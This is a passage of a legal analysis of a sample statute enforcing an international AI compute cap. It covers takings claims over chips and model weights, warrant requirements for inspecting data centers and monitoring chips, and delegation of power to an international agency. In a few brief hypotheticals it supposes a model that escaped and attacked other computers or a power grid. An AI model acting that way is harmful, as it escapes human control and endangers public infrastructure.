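The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Clause 3 of the sample statute makes companies hand over or destroy the weights of every model above the cap and offers no payment. Clause 1 also costs companies money by stopping them from using their chips for the work they bought them for. Under current law, the government would probably owe nothing for the chips or for the training that companies can no longer do, but it might owe a lot for the weights.

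### What a company could say it lost

A company could ask for payment for four things: profits from models it will never train, the lost value of its chips and data centers, its existing weights, and its trade secrets.

A company's claim to compensation for future models could be its largest, but it has the weakest legal basis. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court said that a business's assets are property, but the activity of doing business or making a profit is not. Investors may value an AI company mostly for models it hasn't built yet, so this rule may do more than any other to limit what the government would owe under a ban.

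Companies that had contracts with a frontier developer would also struggle to win compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the mill's whole output for the First World War. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A cloud company that lost a customer because of clause 1 would probably be denied compensation for the same reason.

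Chips and buildings are plainly property. Weights are a harder case.

### Weights as trade secrets

Copyright probably doesn't protect weights, because they have no human author (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). Patents cover specific inventions, while most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret.

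In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data to register a product, and the agency used the data when it considered competitors' applications. The Court held that this use could be a taking, but only for data that Monsanto had submitted while the law guaranteed its confidentiality.

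In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose what was in their products. Musser calls this the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets, and notes that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why.

A company could rely on both cases if it guards its weights closely, but not if it has published them, because they are no longer secret. Someone who downloaded the weights for free would lose only their copy of the file.

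Neither case matches clause 3 exactly, because clause 3 stops the owner from using the secret at all rather than revealing it to competitors. That is at least as bad for the owner. Claims under clauses 4 and 5 would be closer to the precedents. If the Commerce Secretary's public list under clause 4 described a method that only one company knew, the list would destroy the secret. Under clause 5, staff of an international agency could learn how a company trains its models by examining what its chips have computed.

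xAI has already tried a trade secret claim against California's law on training data, alongside its speech claims. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found the company's complaint too generalized and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, Popular AI reports. A company challenging clause 3 would have a much easier time identifying its property, because the weights are a particular file and the company could show how it guards them.

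The xAI case also suggests how the rest of that challenge might go. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) observes that xAI's claim is stronger for models released before California passed the law. Clause 3 would likewise apply to models that companies built when they were legal. But in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) points out that a rule that destroys a secret doesn't fit well with the usual idea of a taking, in which someone else gets the property. The government would make the same argument about weights that a company destroys.

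### Raisins and union organizers

The government must pay for property it physically takes, no matter how good its reasons or how small the loss. The leading case on movable property is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep raisin prices stable, a federal program required growers to give the government part of their crop, 47 percent in 2002–03. Marvin and Laura Horne refused and turned away the trucks that came for the raisins. The government fined them the raisins' market value, about $480,000, plus a penalty of more than $200,000.

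The Court ruled for the Hornes, holding that the government must pay for taking a car just as it must for taking a house. The Hornes conceded that a ban on selling raisins would not have been this kind of taking, even if it cost growers just as much. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends. The distinction between restricting property and taking it helps the government with clause 1, which limits what companies may produce, but hurts it with clause 3, which makes them give something up.

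Under clause 3, a company may surrender or destroy its weights. Surrendering them looks a lot like giving up the raisins in *Horne*, although the government sold the raisins and would only lock the weights away. If the company destroys the weights, the government receives nothing, so *Horne* is easier to distinguish. Congress might therefore reduce its legal risk by removing the option to surrender them.

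A physical taking can also be temporary. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that let union organizers visit farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held 6–3 that the regulation, then 46 years old, took the farmers' property, according to Tovar Jensen's *U.S. Supreme Court Says Regulation Granting Unions Access to Private Farms*. The dissenters feared that governments would have to pay for safety inspections too. The majority answered that inspectors' access is usually a condition of a permit, license or registration, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Finds Fifth Amendment Taking in State Regulation*.

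Clause 5 lets inspectors into data centers without any such permit, so an owner could cite *Cedar Point* whether or not the entry is also an unlawful search. Congress could respond by requiring large data centers to register and accept inspections. It can't attach such conditions to everything, because *Horne* held that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which growers must give up their rights. The Court contrasted raisins, "a healthy snack", with the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. A judge who believed the evidence that frontier models are dangerous would probably treat them like the pesticides. Even if the owner won, the payment for a few days of inspections would be small.

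### Rules that make property worthless

David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already forbade that use. Clause 3 would remove all economic use of the weights, but it is unclear whether the *Lucas* rule covers property other than land.

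Justice Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should know that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is to sell it or make it for sale. *Horne* repeated the main part of that remark without rejecting it. In *Philip Morris*, one judge in the majority thought the *Lucas* compensation rule covered trade secrets, while the other would have limited it to land. If a court did extend the rule to weights, the government could avoid paying only by showing that keeping them was already a nuisance. That might be possible for a model that had escaped and attacked other computers, but it would be very hard for one that a law firm had been using for a year to summarize contracts.

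### The tower above Grand Central

When a rule neither physically takes property nor makes it worthless, courts apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty stories above it, and the city's landmarks commission refused permission. The Supreme Court found no taking because the owners could still use the terminal as a station and earn a reasonable return.

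Courts consider three factors: how much the rule costs the owner, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser calls the meaning of the third "often mysterious". Courts don't give the factors fixed weights, so results are hard to predict, though the government usually wins.

Even a large loss often does not entitle an owner to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a residential area, although it cut the value of one owner's land from about $800,000 to $60,000. Courts also compare the loss with the value of the owner's whole property, not just the part that the rule affects, so the owners of Grand Central could not treat the air above the station as a separate asset that the city had made worthless.

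Expectations depend on what the owner could foresee. In *Monsanto*, the Court thought a company in a long-regulated industry should not expect the government to leave it alone. Frontier AI has no such history, though Hattingh argues that developers in such a new field could not reasonably assume they would never be regulated. That argument is stronger for a duty to publish a summary than for a duty to destroy the product. Timing should also matter, since a company that trained a model in 2023 had little reason to expect clause 3, while one that began a training run after the Senate had consented to the treaty could hardly claim to be surprised.

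### Beer, gold mines, eagle feathers and bump stocks

Kansas banned brewing beer in 1881, when Peter Mugler already owned a brewery there. Mugler argued that the ban took his property, because the building was worth little for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a ban on using property in a way that harms the public's health, morals or safety is not a taking.

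The Court said much the same during national Prohibition. In *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), it upheld a federal ban on weak beer that gave brewers no time to sell their stock. *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925) is closer to clause 3. A Georgia man had bought liquor lawfully and kept it at home for his own use. The state then banned possession, and a sheriff seized the liquor to destroy it. The Court upheld the seizure without payment. The government would surely cite *Samuels*, but judges might disagree about whether it is a natural extension of *Mugler* or is outdated after *Horne*.

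Lower courts disagree about whether safety measures of this kind are exempt from the Takings Clause. The Supreme Court left the question open when it declined to hear two cases about damage from police raids, according to Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split*.

The best precedent for clause 1 is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close to save equipment and workers for war production. The mоne owners sued for compensation and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. The government had not occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of their equipment. Clause 1 is milder in one respect, because a data center, unlike a gold mine, can do other work. But the mining case concerned a temporary wartime order, and a court might be stricter about a permanent ban in peacetime.

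*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) involved the law that protects migratory birds under the treaty upheld in *Missouri v. Holland*, and a similar law protecting eagles. The laws barred traders in Native American artifacts from selling objects made with protected birds' feathers, even if the birds had died before the laws existed. The Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. It also stressed that the traders did not have to surrender anything, whereas clause 3 would require surrender.

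Bump stocks make a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018 the federal government classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, the same period as in clause 3. The Federal Circuit rejected the owners' claims for payment in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). It reasoned that a ban on machine guns already existed when people bought the devices, so the owners never had a secure right to keep them. The Supreme Court undercut that reasoning in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) by holding that bump stocks are not machine guns. The reasoning would not have applied to clause 3 in any case, because no law banned frontier models when companies trained them.

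A ruling about Maryland's separate ban on bump stocks helps the government more. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a divided Fourth Circuit panel held that the state owed owners nothing. It reasoned that they did not have to hand the devices to anyone, and that the *Lucas* rule did not cover personal property. Gun owners have since asked the Supreme Court to decide whether California must pay people who have to give up large ammunition magazines they bought lawfully. Their petition was still pending in August 2026, according to *Supreme Court on AR-15 and Magazine Bans* (2026).

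The government could also claim an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused compensation to oil companies whose Manila depots the U.S. Army had destroyed as Japanese troops approached. The comparison would be persuasive if officials destroyed a model that was attacking a power grid, but much less so for a model that clause 3 lets its owner keep for another 90 days.

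### A hypothetical company with chips and weights

Suppose a company owns chips worth $10 billion and the weights of one model, which it spent $1 billion to train before anyone in Congress had proposed a ban. After the ban, it could sell the chips for $8 billion to buyers who want them for permitted work, such as weather forecasting or running smaller models.

| Test | Chips worth $10 billion | Weights that cost $1 billion |
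|---|---|---|
| Physical appropriation | No taking, since the company keeps them | Probably a taking if it surrenders them, probably not if it destroys them |
| Total loss of value | No taking, since they are still worth $8 billion | A total loss, but the rule may cover only land |
| *Penn Central* factors | Almost certainly no taking | Uncertain |

The chips have lost 20 percent of their value, far less than the brickyard in *Hadacheck* did. Their resale price might fall much further if every frontier company tried to sell at once. Even if the company's chips were worth only $2 billion, the government would have the better argument, because clause 1 doesn't apply to the chips themselves and courts rarely protect owners from a change in the market.

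The *Penn Central* result for the weights could depend on what the judge counts as the whole property. If the judge counts only the weights, the property has lost all its value. If the judge also counts the chips, its value has fallen from $11 billion to $8 billion, or about 27 percent. The company would argue that the weights are a separate product with their own customers. This seems right, since nobody would value a drug company's patent together with its laboratory equipment. The company's expectations also favor it, while the purpose of preventing a catastrophe favors the government.

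If the company won, its compensation could be higher or lower than $1 billion, because *Horne* measures compensation by the property's market value when the government takes it, not by what the owner spent. The weights could be worth several billion dollars if customers were paying heavily for the model, or almost nothing if a newer model below the cap did the same work at a lower price.

### A safety rule or a transfer

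The government's case is weakest where someone else gets what the company loses. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court said that a government action is more likely to be a taking if the government acquires resources for a public function. Companies could make this argument against Clause 2 because the international developer could do the work they had to stop, perhaps for the same customers.

Justice Harlan dissented in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* because he thought, as the trial court had found, that the real purpose of the order closing gold mines was to move their miners into other metal mines. A company could similarly argue that the ban's real purpose was to push its engineers and chips toward the international developer. The majority's ruling suggests that this argument would not be enough by itself, since the government had wanted to redirect resources in that case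 too.

A government that creates a public monopoly doesn't necessarily take its former competitors' property. South Carolina closed its private liquor sellers in 1893 and sold liquor through state dispensaries instead. The state's supreme court first struck down the monopoly, then upheld it after a change of judges. The private sellers lost the right to carry on their trade, but the state did not seize their saloons. Clause 2 likewise gives the international developer a market but does not transfer any company's chips or weights to it.

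The result would change if officials unsealed the surrendered weights and gave them to the developer, which would be as clear an appropriation as taking the raisins was. The same would be true if the government took over private data centers for the developer to use. During the war, the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike and kept them running. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay one mine owner for its losses, although the owners of the closed gold mines got nothing.

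Taking shares in the companies would raise the same problem. Senator Sanders has separately proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* calls this outright confiscation, even though Sanders describes it as a tax, and contrasts it with restricting dangerous uses of AI. That distinction supports clause 1, but by the same reasoning, creating an international developer from stock taken without compensation would be confiscation.

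The government can take property only for public use, even if it pays. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court interpreted "public use" broadly enough to let a city take homes for private redevelopment. A court following *Kelo* would very probably let the government transfer property to an international developer to prevent a catastrophe. Justice Thomas would allow a taking only if the government uses the property or gives the public a legal right to use it. A transfer to a developer partly owned by China might not pass that test.

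### How the statute could pay

Unlike a speech claim, which can stop the government from enforcing a clause, a successful takings claim usually only requires the government to pay. The Tucker Act lets owners sue the federal government for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that courts will not block a taking as long as the owner has a way to get paid. Clause 3 doesn't mention payment, but the company could still sue for it in the Court of Federal Claims.

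Congress should not bar claims for compensation, because a court could then block clause 3 or let a company raise the lack of compensation as a defense if the government tried to punish it. The Hornes used this defense successfully because the farm law left them no other way to bring their claim. Musser notes that the Massachusetts tobacco law failed because it had no procedure for paying the companies.

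The treaty could also block compensation claims, because another federal law bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing claims that grow out of a treaty. In *Dames & Moore*, the government conceded that this law would not stop the company from bringing a takings claim over the Iran agreement, and the Supreme Court agreed. To avoid repeating that dispute, the sample statute should expressly allow companies to sue despite the treaty.

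The statute could also set up its own claims process. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system in which pesticide companies went to arbitration before they could go to court, and Musser recommends something similar for AI. A company could file a claim within a year, with records of the model's training costs and revenue, and arbitrators could value the weights in a closed hearing to protect its secrets. They should use the weights' value from before Congress announced the ban, because the ban could make the weights worthless or, by preventing new competitors, unusually valuable. The company could still ask the Court of Federal Claims to review the result.

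Payment would also help with enforcement, because officials would have great difficulty proving that a company had destroyed every copy of its weights. A company that expected $1 billion for full compliance, and knew it would forfeit the money if a hidden copy turned up, would have a good reason to search its own servers.

The government would also owe less if Congress required the weights to be guarded and cloud access to be monitored, instead of requiring the weights to be destroyed. A company would then keep much of the weights' value, and its claim would look more like that of the traders in *Allard*.

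## When inspectors need a warrant

Clause 5 of the sample statute lets federal and international inspectors enter AI data centers at any time without a warrant. Courts would very probably strike it down as written, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, and under *Reid* a treaty cannot change that. Congress could fairly easily keep most inspections by requiring a warrant, since a judge can approve a routine visit without evidence that the owner has broken the law.

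### Apartments, warehouses and workshops

Police who want to search a home for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant based on *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability that the evidence is there. Safety inspectors could rarely meet that standard, because they usually don't suspect anyone in particular. *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) involved a tenant whom San Francisco prosecuted after he refused three times to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but that inspectors seeking an administrative warrant only had to show that the visit followed reasonable standards, such as a plan to check every old building in a district. In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the warrant requirement to a locked commercial warehouse.

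*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) concerned a law much like clause 5. The law let federal safety inspectors enter almost any workplace at reasonable times without a warrant. An Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor turned an inspector away, and the Court ruled for the contractor. The government had argued that owners would hide hazards if warned. The Court replied that after being turned away, an inspector could get a warrant *ex parte*, without the owner's knowledge, and return unannounced.

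### Liquor, guns, mines and junkyards

Some inspections need no warrant because the business is in a closely regulated industry, whose owners know to expect inspections. The Court recognized this exception for liquor sellers in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970) and for gun dealers in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) it added mines, which it considered among the country's most dangerous workplaces. The mining law required a fixed number of inspections a year. If an owner refused entry, the government had to seek a court order instead of forcing its way in.

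In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld warrantless inspections of automobile junkyards, a major market for stolen cars. Under the Court's test, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the law must limit their timing and scope well enough to substitute for a warrant. New York's law met this test partly because it gave owners notice of regular inspections and confined them to business hours.

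The Court has since made the exception harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five justices held that owners must be able to get a neutral official's ruling before being penalized for refusing. Justice Sotomayor noted that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years, and that hotels, unlike those four, pose no clear and significant risk to the public. Little concludes in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the ruling appears to narrow the exception.

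*Patel* also makes it easier to attack clause 5 as a whole. Los Angeles argued that some searches under its ordinance would be lawful anyway, because the owner would consent or the police would have a warrant. The Court disregarded those searches because the police did not need the ordinance to carry them out. The government therefore could not save clause 5 by promising to get warrants in practice.

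### Whether data centers could qualify

AI data centers are not currently a closely regulated industry. They need building permits and must obey labor and environmental rules, but the same is true of many other businesses, and the Court in *Patel* refused to count such general rules as close regulation.

Congress might be able to change this by regulating them first. A long history of regulation helps, but *Dewey* did not treat it as essential, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. To show danger, the government could use the same evidence it would offer to defend the cap. But clause 5 alone would not be enough. Sotomayor remarked that Los Angeles had wisely not argued that its inspection ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. If a legislature could create the exception just by authorizing searches, it could apply the exception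 to any business.

Congress would therefore have to build a system of regulation with licenses, security standards, chip inventories and regular reports. It should also raise clause 5's threshold of sixteen H100s. A hospital or a film studio could have that many chips, and its owners would have no reason to think they were in a dangerous trade. In *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, a critique of the chemical weapons treaty, Hersey and Ventura (1998) read *Dewey* as requiring a law aimed at a single industry. A license for data centers with several thousand AI chips would come much closer to meeting that requirement than clause 5 does.

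Warrantless inspections of even a licensed industry would have to pass the *Burger* test. The government's interest is substantial, but clause 5 would fail the last part of the test because "at any time" puts no limit on inspectors. Necessity is a closer question. *Patel* suggested that police could guard a hotel register while a judge considered the owner's objection, but an officer at the door of a data center could not stop an engineer in another city from erasing its logs. Inspectors could avoid this problem by getting an ex parte warrant before they arrive. Since the government could get a warrant for a routine visit with one affidavit, it would gain little from years of litigation over the exception to the warrant requirement.

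### The compromise on chemical weapons

The United States had almost the same argument in the 1990s about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows two kinds of inspection. Routine inspections check facilities that have declared certain chemicals. In a challenge inspection, one member country accuses another of cheating and names a place to search, whether or not that place was declared. The treaty's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The accused country must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival.

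The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) told a Senate subcommittee that these inspections could satisfy the Constitution. The department expected most owners to consent. If an owner refused a routine inspection, or a challenge inspection at a declared site, officials would seek an administrative warrant. The department's argument relied partly on the many environmental laws that already governed chemical plants, but it still planned to get warrants. It accepted that a challenge inspection at an undeclared site might need a criminal warrant. If officials lacked the evidence for one, they would not search the site, and the United States would still be complying with the treaty. Paragraph 41 of the treaty's rules on challenge inspections requires a country to give the greatest access it can while "taking into account any constitutional obligations"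 on searches.

Rotunda objected in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors could demand to search a soap factory or a private garage, neither of which is closely regulated. He also rejected two ways around the warrant requirement. One was to rely on the president's national security powers, although the Supreme Court had refused in 1972 to exempt wiretaps of domestic groups on that ground. The other was to make companies give up their Fourth Amendment rights in exchange for government contracts.

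Rotunda also criticized paragraph 41 because only a government can invoke it and it covers only some challenge inspections. The first objection matters little in an American court, where a building's owner can rely on the Fourth Amendment directly. The second is more serious, because paragraph 41 would not excuse the United States if a judge refused to allow a routine inspection.

Hersey and Ventura thought challenge inspections would fail for lack of evidence. A country that requests one must describe its concern but need not prove it or reveal its sources, so American officials might have nothing to show a judge. They also predicted that using paragraph 41 would be politically disastrous. If Iran cited its constitution to keep inspectors out of a factory, Americans would assume it was hiding weapons, and other countries would assume the same about the United States if it did so.

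These critics were writing about a 1997 bill that would also have barred courts from issuing injunctions to stop inspections. By then the U.S. Senate (1997) had attached binding conditions to its consent to the treaty. As one of them required, President Bill Clinton (1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*) certified that the government would get a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection that an owner refused. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms forced the administration to accept the warrant rules.

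Congress wrote the compromise into law in 1998. Under section 6725 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, officials must first ask for consent, which an owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". They then need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection. These rules are stricter than the Justice Department's plan, which would have allowed administrative warrants for challenge inspections at declared sites. They are also a little odd, because a declared plant becomes harder to enter once another country accuses it of cheating. Section 6725 is therefore good evidence of what the Senate would accept from an AI treaty, but it doesn't show that the Constitution requires all of the section's rules.

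### A scheduled visit to a declared data center

Suppose the AI treaty requires countries to declare their large data centers, and the agency picks one in Texas for a routine visit. If the owner refuses entry, federal officials would need an administrative warrant, but they would not need to suspect the owner of wrongdoing to get one.

Congress could copy most of section 6725 of the chemical weapons law. Officials would swear that the AI treaty is in force, that the law requires the data center to make declarations, and that the agency chose it by the agreed method. They would also give the dates of the visit and list what the inspectors want to examine. Under the chemical weapons law, a judge must issue the warrant promptly if the affidavit covers such points. For some chemical plants, that treaty's staff choose sites at random, weighted by location and by what they know about each site.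 The AI agency could hold a similar lottery weighted by the number of chips, which would help convince a judge that nobody had singled out a company for its politics or its trade secrets.

The AI law could not copy the chemical weapons law's limits on what inspectors may see. That law generally keeps research data out of inspections unless the treaty requires access, but inspectors enforcing the AI law may need to look at research runs to find out whether one exceeded the cap. The warrant should instead name particular records, such as chip inventories and logs of how many operations each job used. Inspectors could then ask for more only if those records were inconsistent.

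The owner's best objection would be that the visit is really a criminal search, since knowingly exceeding the cap is a felony. Under *Burger*, police may use evidence of crime they come across during a genuine regulatory inspection. But if prosecutors already suspected the company and used the agency's visit to look for proof, they would need a criminal warrant.

If a judge refused the warrant, the inspectors would have to stay out. The most likely reason would be a mistake, such as the agency breaking its own rules when it chose the site, and officials could correct it and apply again. The treaty should excuse the delay. Its exception for constitutional limits should cover routine visits as well as challenge inspections, which would avoid the gap Rotunda found in paragraph 41.

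### A warehouse that China wants to search

Suppose China accuses an American company of hiding 5,000 H100s in an undeclared warehouse in Ohio. Running at half speed, the chips could reach the cap in about seven weeks. If the owner refused entry, officials would probably need a criminal warrant. A judge would have to find probable cause from all the circumstances, including how China knows about the chips and how reliable its information is, so an accusation alone would not be enough.

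Hersey and Ventura's worry about evidence is weaker here than it was for chemical weapons, because American investigators could look for their own evidence. Someone can make a nerve agent in a small room, but 5,000 H100s at full power draw about 3.5 megawatts before cooling, as much as some 3,000 homes. Investigators could compare the warehouse's electricity bills with its supposed use, trace chip shipments, and photograph rooftop cooling equipment from an airplane. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that officials did not need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant's open areas from the air, though it said the company could expect privacy inside its buildings. China would also have good reason to share some of its intelligence if it really wanted the search.

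The sample statute would make this warrant harder to get because it forbids training above the cap but does not forbid owning undeclared chips. Officials would need evidence of a forbidden training run or some other violation, and evidence of undeclared chips alone would not be enough. Congress should require owners to declare large groups of chips and make it a crime to knowingly hide them.

If the judge still refused, nobody could enter, and the owner would have done nothing wrong by withholding consent. The United States would then need an exception like paragraph 41 to avoid breaking the treaty. The chemical weapons treaty also requires a country that limits access to make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation another way. American officials could offer China the electricity records or a tour of the outside of the building. The United States would have to accept similar answers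 from China. Hersey and Ventura are right that such answers may not reassure anyone, but the alternative is to promise searches that an American court would stop.

In an emergency, officers could act before getting a warrant. If they had good evidence that someone in the warehouse was about to destroy the records, they could secure the building while they applied for a warrant. If a model there were attacking a power grid, they could go in and stop it.

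### Company records and customers' files

Inspectors could learn a lot without visiting a company by using administrative subpoenas, which officials can issue without a judge's approval or probable cause. The Supreme Court approved of these subpoenas in *Patel*. A company that objects can ask a judge or another neutral official to cancel or narrow the subpoena before it faces a penalty. Federal agencies had about 335 separate powers to issue them in 2002, so it would not be unusual for Congress to add another. A corporation also has no privilege against self-incrimination, so OpenAI could not withhold its training logs on the ground that they would prove a crime.

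Data that belongs to a cloud company's customers is harder to get. If a Texas start-up rents chips from a Seattle cloud company, inspectors might want to read the start-up's code to find out what it trained. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 but has since refused to extend it to some kinds of digital data.

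The most recent refusal was the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia used a warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 meters of a credit union. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google record his location. The Court held that getting the data was a search, even though the data covered only a short time. It compared location records to the emails and documents that people keep on Google's servers and still regard as their own. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) notes.

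*Chatrie* concerned a person's movements, so it does not settle what protection a start-up has. Its comparison still suggests that inspectors would need a warrant to read the start-up's code, training data or weights, even if the cloud company were willing to hand them over. A hotel clerk likewise can't consent to a police search of a guest's room. Billing records that show how many chips the start-up rented, and for how long, look more like bank records, so a subpoena to the cloud company would probably be enough to get them.

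The federal Stored Communications Act may also apply. It covers cloud providers and requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). If a judge refused a warrant for the start-up's files, inspectors could still use the billing records and try to build a better case. They should not ask for the files of every customer who rented many chips. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a warrant for the location data of everyone near a crime was a *general warrant*, the kind of open-ended search that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

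### Monitoring chips from a distance

A treaty might also require AI chips to report continuously on their own use. No court has ruled on such a system, and whether it would require a warrant probably depends on how much the chips reveal.

Officials conduct a search if they physically intrude on protected property to get information or violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. Attaching a monitor to a company's chips without its consent would probably be a search under the first test. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a suspect's car by attaching a GPS tracker to it and following its movements. If Nvidia built the monitor into the chips before it sold them, officials would not be intruding on the buyer's property, but the buyer could still claim a violation of privacy. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents hid a radio beeper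 in a can of chemicals with the seller's consent. The Court held that selling the can to the suspects was not a search, but that tracking it inside a private house was.

Congress could probably require declared data centers to report the total operations of each large job without a warrant for each report, because a data center is not a house and the count reveals little about anyone's private life. The government could also describe the count as a required report. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that banks must report large cash transactions by their customers, and federal law makes many power plants measure their emissions continuously. Under *Patel*, Congress should let a company challenge the requirement before paying a penalty. Challengers could cite *Chatrie*, where the Court refused to exempt a search just because it collected only a little information. But that case concerned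 intimate facts about a person, and a court would be less protective of a company's operation counts.

Monitoring that copied code, training data or weights would be much harder to defend. It would amount to a permanent search of the company's files, and administrative warrants are poorly suited to that because they normally cover visits of limited length. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police eavesdrop for two months based on a single application. To get this kind of access, officials would probably need evidence of a particular violation and a warrant that specified the files and expired within weeks.

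If a judge refused to allow such close monitoring, the chips could still report totals, and the agency could request an ordinary visit when the numbers looked wrong. If a court struck down that reporting too, the agency would have to rely on visits, subpoenas and the owners' consent. The treaty should name these substitutes, because China might otherwise treat the loss of data from American chips as a reason to turn off its own monitors.

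## Whether an international body can be given authority over Americans

Clause 6 of the sample statute lets an international agency lower the compute cap, and the new cap binds Americans thirty days later without a vote in Congress. A court would probably strike this clause down, because training above the new cap would be a felony that no American official had chosen to create. The agency could still do most of what the treaty needs if an American official made each final decision.

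### From advice to orders

Congress could give the agency four kinds of role, listed here from the least power to the most:

1. The agency recommends a new cap, and an American official decides whether to adopt it.
2. The agency's new cap takes effect unless the United States objects by a deadline.
3. The new cap takes effect automatically, as in clause 6.
4. The agency deals with American companies directly. It orders them to stop, grants or refuses them permission to train, and hears their appeals.

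The *nondelegation doctrine* bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power without an intelligible principle to guide its use. Article II's Appointments Clause governs how the government must choose its officers. Article III gives the judicial power of the United States to federal courts, and the Fifth Amendment requires due process. The table gives the likely result for each design.

| Design | Nondelegation | Appointments Clause | Judicial power | Due process |
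|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency advises | Valid with clear criteria | Valid | No problem | Valid with notice |
| Cap applies unless the US objects | Uncertain | Uncertain | No problem | Valid with notice |
| Cap applies automatically | Probably invalid | Probably invalid | No problem | Valid with notice |
| Agency commands companies and judges appeals | Probably invalid | Very probably invalid | Probably invalid if no court can review the result | Probably invalid |

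### Phone bills and coal prices

The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much power, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Court rejected the latest such challenge in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies must pay into the fund, and Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount but named no figure. In early 2022 the charge was 25.2 percent of a company's revenue from interstate and international service.

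The Court upheld the scheme 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority, and must give more guidance for decisions that affect the whole economy than for narrow technical ones. The word "sufficient" set a maximum as well as a minimum, because the law also specified whom the fund should help and with what kinds of service.

Clause 6 gives far less guidance. It sets no standard for when the agency should lower the cap and no minimum, so the agency could cut it to zero. Congress probably could not give that power even to the Secretary of Commerce. Congress could fix this fairly easily by tying cuts to improvements in training methods. In the FCC case, the Court accepted an instruction to the commission to support an "evolving level" of service because the criteria stayed the same while the technology changed.

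The prison term makes vague guidance from Congress riskier. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, making it a crime to manufacture them. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance when an official's decision creates a crime, because the conditions in the drug law would have been enough even under a stricter standard.

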